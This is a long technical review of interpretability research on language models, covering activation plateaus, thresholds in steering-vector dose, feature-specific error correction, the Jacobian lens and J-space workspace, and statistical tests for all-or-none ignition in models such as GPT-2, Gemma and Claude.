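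The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Turning the activation that far by adding a vector at right angles to it would take a relative dose of 0.84. When Heimersheim and Mendel started from a random vector with similar statistics instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately. This plateau, where the output barely changes, is therefore specific to the regions around activations that the model produces.

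They also found that turning an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than turning it towards a random one. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better random baseline that may account for much of the difference.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. When the prompts were dissimilar, the last layer's output changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. It changed almost linearly between similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". They concluded that the residual stream contains large stable regions, each holding prompts that lead to similar predictions.

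They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2 9B.

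### How flat a plateau is

Some of the flatness comes from the way researchers measure the output. Heimersheim and Mendel plotted KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another and is zero when the two are equal. Suppose a model gives two tokens equal probability, and a push changes the difference between their logits by x. The KL divergence is then

KL = log((1 + eˣ) / 2) − x/2

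which is close to x²/8 when x is small. It is 0.02 for x = 0.4 and 0.43 for x = 2, so a push five times as large has about 22 times the measured effect. The curve starts flat even though the logits moved in a straight line and no layer damped anything.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, confirmed this in a real model. They pushed the activation after the last layer, where no later layers could damp it, and KL divergence still rose like a step. This objection does not undermine the contrast between real and random starting points, because Heimersheim and Mendel used the same measure for both.

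For their main results, Giglemiani and colleagues measured the distance between the pushed and unpushed activations after the last layer of GPT-2 Small. On this measure, the response started as a sloping line and steepened later. They recorded the point at which the slope had changed by more than 10% of its starting value, and the point at which the response rose fastest. Dividing by the typical activation length of 56 gives these relative doses:

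| Direction of the push | Response leaves the straight line | Response rises fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Towards another real activation | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Towards a random activation | 0.27 | 0.47 |

A sloping start is what calculus predicts for any smooth network. If F is the computation from the push to the last layer, a small push of size ε in direction u gives

‖F(a + εu) − F(a)‖ ≈ ε · ‖Ju‖

where J, the Jacobian, lists how much each output number changes per unit of change in each input number. The response grows in proportion to ε unless Ju is exactly zero. A plateau is therefore a matter of degree: the slope is small near the normal activation and much larger further out.

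### Which parts of the network do it

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large by blending the activations of two texts that differed only in the last token. Each additional layer between the blend and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the border between them sharper. Earlier layers contributed somewhat more than later ones, but no single layer produced the effect alone.

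A toy calculation shows how slight bends add up. Let x be how far an activation has moved from text A (x = 0) to text B (x = 1), and suppose that each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. Over three layers, an activation that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12 and then 0.04, almost back at A. One that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.78, 0.88 and then 0.96, almost at B. The one-equation model of ignition produces the same result by passing activity repeatedly around a loop.

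To find out which part of each layer caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the output of every attention part with its average over the whole blend, so that it could no longer respond to the change. This hardly affected the plateaus, but doing the same to the feed-forward parts removed them. The feed-forward parts were also least sensitive to their inputs on the plateaus and most sensitive at the border. These results come from one model, and some pairs of texts gave no plateau.

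Normalisation, which rescales the activation vector at the start of each part of a layer, may also contribute, since it should damp a push that only lengthens the vector. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes in length with changes in direction of equal size. By the last layer, the changes in length had grown 7.8-fold and the changes in direction 24.8-fold. Normalisation therefore gives little protection against a change in direction, which is the main effect of a small steering vector.

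Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had retrained to work without normalisation, and its plateaus were almost the same. But that model was originally trained with normalisation, so it may have kept behaviour that normalisation helped to produce. In the standard model, activation vectors become shorter near the border. A push of fixed size rotates a short vector more than a long one, so normalisation may still help to sharpen the border.

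Later layers can also weaken a push without producing a plateau. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. The vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of −0.15 to −0.3, while unrelated vectors would have a similarity near zero. This cancellation appears during pretraining and strengthens as training continues. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit, which could explain why steering needs such large doses.

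However, this kind of cancelling is a poor explanation for a threshold, because the correction grew roughly in proportion to what the previous layer had added. If a layer removes 30% of every push, doubling the push still doubles what remains, so the response is still a straight line, with a lower slope. GPT-2 and Phi also lack the mechanism, but Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in both.

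### Interference and error correction

A leading explanation for why training would produce plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for those concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each active concept causes faint false readings for many others. If a network computes with these concepts, the false readings will build up from layer to layer unless something removes them.

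Suppose 100 concepts are active, each with strength 1, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Together the 100 concepts produce a false reading of about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16 for an absent concept. A neuron that outputs zero for readings below 0.5 would remove this noise and still pass on a genuine reading of 1, but it would also remove a steering push of 0.3. On this account, steering curves start flat as a by-product of noise removal.

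The theory predicts that a push along one concept's direction should get past the correction more easily than an equally large push divided between two concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in Gemma-2 9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. For each direction they found the breaking angle, at which the change first reached a threshold. To set the threshold for a pair of directions, they took the largest response to each direction and halved the smaller one.

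Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the breaking angles for two directions, and s the sine for a mixture of them with proportions cos φ and sin φ. They fitted

(s · cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s · sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either pure direction, after allowing for how sensitive each direction is. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, s exceeds s₁ by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives the last column here:

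| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen to change later layers most | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
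| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The randomly paired differences are the most demanding control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made them the same way as concept vectors, by averaging 30 differences between activations, but the paired texts had no concept in common. The result for concept vectors held in five other models, at later layers, and when the researchers added the vector instead of rotating the activation. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation.

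The effect is consistent but small. If every concept had its own independent threshold, p would be infinite and an even mixture would need a push 41% larger. The true effect may be larger than measured, because the vectors only approximate the model's own concepts. In a toy network with known concepts, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

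Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might have another cause. Training may simply make a network robust to small disturbances, or later layers may pull an activation back towards the region of normal activations, without treating each concept separately. The exponents show that some directions are special, but not that noise removal is the reason.

### From plateaus to steering vectors

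The plateau is probably narrower for a steering vector than for random pushes, because engineers choose steering vectors for their effect. At every angle in the Gemma experiment, the wealth and gender vectors changed the later layers more than random directions did for at least 63% of the starting activations. When the layer 2 activation was turned 30° towards poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a person too poor to buy food. When it was turned 20° towards the feminine end of the gender vector, the model described a woman with earrings. Both angles, which correspond to relative doses of about 0.58 and 0.36, are well below the 40° at which GPT-2 Small began to respond to random turns.

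Some regions along steering directions are insensitive to small pushes. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a few later layers changed. They describe the stretches where it changed slowly as basins. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from compliant answers lay in one basin and activations from refusals in another. Along directions that separate languages, English, Chinese and Greek each had its own basin.

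Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to choose a separate dose for each token. To steer from English to Chinese, they set the dose so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% with the best fixed dose to 6.6%, and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. The best possible dose for each token would have left 3.9% non-Chinese. The geometry of the basins therefore gives some information about the right dose. The improvement is weaker evidence for a threshold, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the best dose depends on context even in a model without plateaus.

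The response also depends on which layer is pushed. Most plateau experiments apply the push at the first or second layer and measure its effect near the last. Engineers usually steer a third to half of the way through the network, which leaves fewer layers to flatten the response. When Janiak and colleagues moved the push in Qwen2-1.5B from the first layer to the seventh of 28, the response curve became smoother but still had a clear jump.

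The biggest difference between the plateau experiments and practical steering is the number of positions changed. The experiments usually change only the last token, whereas engineers often steer every token. Finlayson and colleagues pushed only the first token of an answer into the refusal basin, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. The usual method produces refusals with weaker pushes at every position. If later layers erased each of those weak pushes completely, repeating them would have no effect. But plateaus take many layers to form, so attention may combine small pushes from hundreds of positions before later layers have damped them. That would shorten or remove the flat region, though none of these experiments measured a plateau while steering every token.

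### What the logits do at low doses

The two explanations predict different relationships between dose and the difference between two logits. On the log-odds account, the difference changes linearly with dose, so the slope is the same at a relative dose of 0.02 as at 0.3. If a plateau damps small pushes, the slope is small at first and increases near the plateau's border. Bigelow and colleagues derive the linear relationship by treating the concept's probability as a logistic function of the activation at the steered layer. Their derivation leaves out the later layers, where plateaus form.

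The clearest logit evidence for plateaus comes from three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. As Janiak and colleagues moved from one prompt's activation to the other's, the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions stayed nearly flat, jumped, and levelled off again. Plateaus can therefore reach the logits, but these pushes went from one whole activation to another, at one position after the first layer.

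Experiments with actual steering vectors support the straight line better. Xu and colleagues measured log-odds that changed roughly linearly near a dose of zero, and the logit difference rose smoothly in the GPT-2 experiment of Ismail and colleagues. The questionnaire ratings of Yu and colleagues were also almost linear, but they are less decisive because they stop at a relative dose of 0.20. In GPT-2 Small, the response to a push only begins to steepen at about 0.22, so both explanations allow a straight line over the range that Yu and colleagues tested.

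Other measurements are too coarse to detect a short flat stretch. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same seven doses as Tan and colleagues, spaced 0.5 apart, so a flat stretch that ended before 0.5 would fall between two measurements.

In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise, far smaller than any steering dose, to the activations of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked its size relative to the activation. Noise of 1% shrank through the later layers when it was added in the middle of the network or later, but grew when it was added early. Noise of 0.01% grew wherever it was added. A plateau should damp the smaller noise at least as strongly as the larger, so this result is evidence against one. Jing and colleagues suggest that only larger disturbances engage the network's nonlinear parts, such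 as normalisation and the softmax in attention.

Numerical error may explain part of this. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors can reach about 0.05%, several times the size of the smaller push. They argue that the change from growth to shrinkage is too gradual to be an artefact, but the effect of rounding errors would also fade gradually as the push grew. The shrinkage may not be evidence of damping either, because activations lengthen from layer to layer, and a disturbance that no layer changed would still become smaller relative to them.

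A more direct test would apply a steering vector that is known to work, at relative doses from about 0.01 to 0.5, first at one position and then at every position. It would record the logit difference for each prompt separately, since averaging could hide the flat stretches.

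## Whether there are two distinct states at the threshold

Recording each prompt separately also lets researchers test for the third mark of ignition, two distinct states at a single dose. Finding two states would be stronger evidence than a steep average curve, because a strict scorer or the softmax can also make an average rise steeply. In either case, the network's internal response to a prompt at its threshold would be intermediate. If steering ignites the network, intermediate responses should be rare.

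The test works only if the response measure allows intermediate values. A keyword search that returns only yes or no will sort replies into two groups no matter how smoothly the network responded.

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for this pattern inside Claude, although they varied the mixture of two input words rather than a steering dose. Part of their evidence depends on a new method for reading a model's activations.

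### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. For each layer ℓ, they averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

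J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t  (t′ ≥ t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying the average by W, the model's stored vectors for the vocabulary, gives one direction per token. Moving the activation along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later. Applied to an activation h, the lens gives every token a score:

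softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling. The top of the resulting list is a short description of the activation in words. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what that prompt happens to do with the concept.

The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. The number of directions must be limited because Claude has more tokens than dimensions, so unlimited combinations could reach almost any point. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they explain less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

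The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, coherent concepts from layer 38 to layer 92, and mainly the next token after that. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle stretch the workspace and layer 38 its onset. These numbers appear to be percentages of the model's depth. Dehaene and Naccache, who worked from drafts of the paper, refer to layers 9–13 and 18–22 where the published version has 38–54 and 75–92, which is consistent with converting a 24-step scale to percentages.

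### A blend of two countries

To create an ambiguous input, Gurnee and colleagues used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country that was a blend of two. In place of the country's embedding, which is the vector that enters the first layer, they used

e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

so that α = 0 gives country B, α = 1 gives country A, and values in between give a word that does not exist. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, or 640 combinations, and swept α from 0 to 1 in each.

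At every layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. If h_B and h_A are those two activations, this share is

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

It is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction, and it does not depend on the Jacobian lens.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, with a 30% blend giving a share of about 0.3. From around layer 38, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about layer 21 and layer 42. This range was slightly narrower for the part of the activation along the two countries' lens directions than for the rest, and it reached its final width at an earlier layer.

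Gurnee and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the input was most ambiguous on average, then plotted each sentence's share. In early layers the shares clustered near 0.5, as the input did. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part were clearly bimodal, while many of the shares for the other part were still near 0.5. Deeper in the workspace, the shares for both parts were bimodal, more so for the J-space part.

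This is the clearest sign of two states in a language model so far, but α here is a proportion in a mixture of inputs, and at α = 1 the input is an ordinary country name. A steering dose has no such endpoint, and raising it pushes the activation further from anything the model normally computes. The mixture also enters before the first layer and passes through all the layers in which the switch forms. A steering vector added halfway through the model skips those layers, and the later ones may or may not produce a similar switch.

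The result resembles the activation plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found when they moved an activation from one prompt's value to another's. Both experiments move between two normal activations through unusual ones, and in both the response sharpens over many layers. If later layers pull unusual activations towards familiar ones, a blend of France and Japan would end up as one or the other even without a loop that amplifies the signal. Gurnee and colleagues write that it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles the sharp ignition seen in brains.

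### What the theory's proponents asked for

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while the Anthropic team was still adding experiments, partly in response to their questions. They wrote in their first draft that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated" and kept that sentence in the final version. They accept that a concept's strength in the workspace can vary, but their theory requires its presence there to be all-or-none.

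They proposed showing a picture at different levels of contrast to a model that handles images. If the workspace ignites, the J-space response should show a threshold as contrast increases, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. They also suggested presenting pictures exactly at the threshold to test whether the J-space response is bimodal across runs. A test of competition would ask the model to hold two things in mind at once, since one should keep the other out of the workspace.

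Dehaene and Naccache's commentary includes the country experiment among its later results and describes the outcome as a quick transition to an "all-or-none representation" of one possibility. But the experiment tests how a model chooses between two concepts. The weights of the two countries always add up to 1, so the input always contains a country at full strength. The contrast experiment would test whether a single weak concept enters the workspace at all, as the masked-digit experiments did in people. A closer equivalent with words would blend one country with a neutral filler word and increase the country's share from zero.

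Gurnee and colleagues also tested for competition by telling Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. At tokens where the lens showed one of the two, it also showed the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. Two plain concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same tokens about as often as in the control (46%, compared with 53%).

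The answer to the sum reached the lens's top five tokens at some point in 95% of trials when the sum was Claude's only task. This fell moderately, to 72%, when Claude also had to hold a concept. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the system has limited capacity, but they consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

### A steepness score that runs across layers

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) tried to measure ignition in twelve models with a single number. Del Cul and colleagues had plotted brain responses against the visibility of a digit. Rahbar replaced visibility with depth in the model and measured how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next.

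For each model and task, Rahbar trained a simple classifier at every layer to read some property of a sentence from the activations, such as whether it was grammatical. The classifier's accuracy at layer ℓ was then fitted with

accuracy = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

where ℓ₀ is the layer at the middle of the rise and β is its steepness, the Ignition Index. Rahbar also varied how much of the input survived, by replacing words with a blank token at random. Signal strength ran from 0 (everything masked) to 1 (an intact sentence) in six steps.

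The main control repeated the procedure with randomly shuffled labels. The mean index was 113.1 with the real labels and 11.8 with the shuffled ones, so the index doesn't merely reflect the classifiers' ability to memorise. But this control doesn't show that the real transitions are abrupt, because accuracy with shuffled labels stays near chance at every layer, which leaves no rise to fit.

Standard transformers averaged 130.0 and Mamba models, which have no attention, averaged 68.7. Rahbar interprets this as a sign that attention works as a global broadcast.

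The index can't establish whether there is a threshold in dose, because it measures how quickly accuracy rises with depth at one fixed signal strength. A property could become readable within a single layer at every signal strength, while the reading at that layer grew smoothly with strength. The index would then be very high even though the model had no dose threshold. Accuracy is also an average over many answers, so it can't show whether individual responses fall into two groups.

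Rahbar predicted that a stronger signal would make the rise across layers steeper, but the data did not confirm this. Several models had their highest scores at low or intermediate strengths. Rahbar suggests that a weak signal either gets through at a single layer or fails completely. A simpler explanation is that the fits were unreliable. The fitting procedure capped β at 300, and 23% of the fits hit the cap, mostly at low signal strengths, where accuracy is near chance and the curve therefore has almost no shape.

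The data also can't distinguish a slope of 10 from one of 100, because either rise would fit between two neighbouring layers. Rahbar describes the width of a logistic rise from 10% to 90%, which is 4.39 divided by the slope β, as a number of layers. A slope of 113 would then mean a transition 0.04 layers wide, but the classifiers are a whole layer apart.

The graphs in the paper instead measure depth as a fraction of the model, from 0 to 1. On that scale, a slope of 113 corresponds to a transition about half a layer wide in a 12-layer model, 0.9 of a layer in a 24-layer model and 2.5 layers in a 64-layer model. Such a transition would be barely measurable, and only in the deepest models. At the cap of 300, the transition would be narrower than one layer even in a 64-layer model.

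The widths in the paper's table fit neither reading. For Gemma 2 2B, the table lists a slope of 204 and a width of 3.8, but the formula gives a width of 0.02 for that slope. The listed widths could be percentages of depth, averaged over separate fits, but Rahbar doesn't define them that way.

The difference in slope between transformers and Mamba may be real despite these problems, since it remained when Rahbar removed the capped fits (77.2 compared with 36.4). If depth is scaled from 0 to 1, a jump between two layers also gets a higher slope in a model with more layers. The Mamba models were among the deepest, so this would tend to raise their slopes. But the size of the difference means little, because the averages include many slopes too steep to measure.

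### How different thresholds imitate two states

Prompts with different thresholds can produce the artefact van Rooyen warns about, in which results form two clusters at one dose even though no prompt's response jumps. For example, two prompts might both have log-odds that rise by 1 per unit of dose, with prompt A reaching a probability of 50% at a dose of 3 and prompt B at a dose of 9.

| Dose | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
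|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |
| 12 | 99.99% | 95% | 98% |

Both kinds of prompt pass through 50% as the dose rises, but an experimenter would see this only by testing each prompt at a range of doses. Testing fifty prompts of each kind only at a dose of 6 would show half of them near 5%, half near 95% and none in between. The spread between prompts is also largest at that dose, which is the sign of two states that Sergent and colleagues looked for in brain recordings.

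The probabilities can have two peaks across prompts even if the prompts do not come in two kinds. Suppose that prompt i has log-odds k(α − θᵢ) at dose α, and that the thresholds θᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. When the dose equals the average threshold, the log-odds have a single peak at 0 and a standard deviation of kτ. The softmax converts them to probabilities by stretching the middle of the scale and squeezing the ends, which produces two peaks whenever kτ is greater than √2, or about 1.4.

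| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Prompts below 10% or above 90% | Prompts between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 58% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 58% | 8% |

A standard deviation of 2 is quite possible for a varied set of prompts. The unsteered odds of mentioning Paris, for example, would then typically be about seven times higher or lower than the median. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities removes this form of the artefact, because the log-odds keep their single peak. It does not help when the prompts really fall into two groups, like A and B, whose log-odds at a dose of 6 are +3 and −3.

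### Counting false alarms in simulations

Van Rooyen measured how often this artefact would cause a test for two states to give the wrong answer. Researchers had adapted the test from brain research for use on a language model. Van Rooyen's method, called a cross-entropy audit, runs the test on simulated data for which the correct answer is known and counts the errors.

The simulated experiment gives a language model texts containing 0 to 8 clues about an unnamed concept, such as a particular animal. The number of clues is the dose, and the response is the output of a classifier that detects the concept from one layer. Each simulated dataset has 64 concepts, with 168 trials per concept.

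The test compares two statistical descriptions of these responses. In the graded one, the responses at each dose form a single bell curve whose centre moves up with the dose. In the two-state one, each trial is in either a low or a high state, and the dose changes how many trials are in the high state. The test fits both descriptions to the responses for some of the concepts and compares the probabilities they give to the responses for the others. The result is two states if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely on the side favouring the two-state description, a graded response if it lies entirely on the other side, and no decision if it includes zero.

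Van Rooyen generated 12,000 graded datasets of twelve types and tested them using the same two descriptions that Sergent and colleagues had used for people. The test wrongly indicated two states in 989 datasets. Of these errors, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets in which thresholds varied most between concepts, with a standard deviation of two clues. The test was undecided in the other 349 and correct in none. When the standard deviation was one clue, the test produced no false results and was undecided in 25 datasets.

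The graded description failed because it assumes that every concept has the same threshold. When thresholds vary, responses are most spread out at middle doses, but the graded description only allows the spread to rise, fall or dip in the middle. The two-state description fits better, even though it is wrong, because it allows the spread to peak there. Most of the other errors came from concepts with much noisier responses than the rest.

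The audited version of the test adds graded descriptions in which thresholds or noise levels differ between concepts. It classified none of the 12,000 graded datasets as having two states, and correctly identified 599 of the 600 that did. These figures somewhat overstate the test's accuracy, because every graded dataset came from a description the test could fit, none was borderline, and the two-state datasets were easy to detect.

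The audited version also produces unreliable 95% intervals, a fault that these counts don't show. The intervals should contain the average of the version's own estimates about 95% of the time, and van Rooyen had set 90% as the minimum. They fell below that minimum for six of the twelve types of graded data, though chance could explain two of the six shortfalls. In the worst case, where noise levels differed most between concepts, only 21.6% of the intervals contained the average, probably because a single unusual concept could dominate a dataset's score. The faulty intervals caused no false reports only because all the estimates were far from zero. Van Rooyen therefore considers the test unfit for a final decision until the intervals are repaired.

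Standard statistical tests for two clusters did worse on the same data. Hartigan's dip test, which checks for a gap between two peaks, gave no false positives but detected only 18 of the 600 two-state datasets. It misses overlapping states because an even mixture of two equally wide bell curves has a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A common rule for choosing between one bell curve and two selected two curves in 5,577 of the 12,000 graded datasets.

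Van Rooyen also ran the test once on real activations from one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, using 16 concepts. The result was graded, even with the unchanged human descriptions. This was a trial run of the software with far fewer concepts than the simulations had, so it is at most weak evidence that clues in a text build up gradually.

The audit also slightly weakens the human evidence. In the brain recordings, the two-state description was better than the graded one by only about 0.003 nats (units of natural log-probability) per trial. When Van Rooyen let both descriptions allow for responses that arrive early or late and vary in size, the estimated advantage was 0.0046 nats, with an interval from −0.0003 to 0.0094, so it could be zero. In the session without a task, the graded description ranked highest from 225 to 645 milliseconds, but its lead was not significant after correcting for the number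 of time windows.

### The country experiment again

The artefact also affects how to interpret the blended countries. Gurnee and colleagues chose a separate α for each pair, which removes differences between pairs. But van Rooyen points out that the sentences within a pair can still have different thresholds, and that alone could make the shares cluster at both ends.

The range of α over which the share goes from 10% to 90% became much narrower between the early layers and the workspace. Differences between sentences can't explain this narrowing, because the range was computed for each sentence separately. This is good evidence that each input switches abruptly from one country to the other, and the bimodal histogram adds little to it.

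The histogram could not add much because a trained model is deterministic. The same input gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding errors. Unlike a brain, whose state varies between trials, the model has only one response to a given blend in a given sentence, and a single response can't be bimodal. All the variation in the histogram came from using different countries and sentences.

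### What a steering study would need

A test for two distinct states under steering would have to introduce variation deliberately, and the meaning of the result depends on the source of that variation. Sampling the next token at random is the easiest method but the least useful. If "yes" and "no" each have a 50% probability, about half the samples will be "yes" and half "no", even though the network was in the same intermediate state every time. Later words build on the first, so judges' scores for whole replies can also form two clusters.

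Rewording the prompt changes the network's state before any token is chosen, but it also changes the threshold, which can produce the artefact. A third option is to keep the prompt fixed and add a small random vector to its activations on each run. This is the closest equivalent to the changing state of a brain, and it lets the experimenter choose the amount of noise.

Even then, two clusters may not mean two states, because any smooth S-curve will produce them with enough noise. Suppose the response to one prompt follows a logistic curve that rises from 10% to 90% over a dose range of width w. Noise that acts like a random change in dose, with standard deviation σ, gives the log-odds of the response a standard deviation of 4.39σ/w. Two clusters appear once this exceeds the same limit of 1.4, which happens when σ is more than about a third of w. If w is 0.1 in relative dose, a σ of about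 0.03 is enough.

The width w for individual prompts is therefore the quantity to measure. A single pass through a transformer computes a continuous function of the dose, so some dose always gives an intermediate response. The practical question is whether the range of such doses is narrow compared with the variation that ordinary changes of wording produce. The test already outlined for plateaus, with a working steering vector and a separate logit difference for each prompt, could be extended to measure it:

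1. Find each prompt's approximate threshold with a coarse set of relative doses.
2. Test about twenty closely spaced doses around that threshold, separately for each prompt.
3. At each dose, also record the position of the activation at several later layers between its unsteered value and its value at a good working dose.
4. Subtract αv from the activation before measuring its position. The residual stream carries the steering vector forward, so the position would otherwise change with the dose even if no later layer responded.
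5. Repeat the doses nearest the threshold with several known amounts of noise, and with a random vector of the same length in place of the steering vector.
6. Run the same analysis on simulated graded data with the thresholds and noise levels found in the real data, and count how often it reports two states.

If steering works by shifting log-odds smoothly, the logit difference will change linearly with dose through each prompt's threshold, and any clusters will disappear when doses are plotted relative to each prompt's own threshold. If later layers instead force a choice, as they seem to for blended countries, w will shrink with each layer after the steered one, and the logit difference will jump within a narrow range of doses for nearly every prompt.

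## Whether a strong push reaches many tasks at once

Wide reach, the fourth mark of ignition, involves two claims about a steered language model. The first is that some directions in the residual stream influence many tasks, and experiments on Claude support it well. The second is that this influence switches on at the same dose for all of those tasks. The evidence on this claim is more limited and, so far, suggests that the tasks don't share a single threshold.

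### One swap, several answers

Gurnee and colleagues tested the first claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by exchanging one concept for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream. To replace France with China, they measured how much of the activation lay along each country's direction and exchanged the two amounts. If v_F and v_C are the directions and c_F and c_C the amounts, the activation becomes

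h + (c_F − c_C) · (v_C − v_F)

This is ordinary steering along the difference between two directions. The dose is set by how much more strongly the activation represents France than China. The researchers made the same change at every prompt position in a band of middle layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the work, reports the results for four questions about France. After the swap, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one answer.

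The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%). Two strengths are too few to show where the effect begins. The counts are also per question, so they don't show how often all four answers about a country changed together.

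Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens directions for number words may not match the ones the model uses. The dose may also contribute, because a weak original concept makes c_F − c_C small, which makes the push small.

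A larger dose does not make up for a poor direction, though. The researchers took ordinary difference-of-means vectors for a set of concepts and split each into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to swap in a different item using pushes of equal length. The new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder. In another experiment, they added a concept to the user's message and asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. Two vectors with the same relative dose can therefore differ greatly in how many tasks they reach.

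### Tasks the swap does not reach

Even a well-chosen direction does not affect everything. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude eight passages and swapped the J-space direction for the passage's language with that of another. In one example, they replaced Spanish with French:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
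| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in every kind of task, so the information was present even where changing it had no effect.

A second experiment used the number of characters in a line of text. When asked for the number, Claude answered "46" without the swap and "65" after a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties. When asked for the first letter of the number, it changed its answer from F to S. But when it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place with or without the swap.

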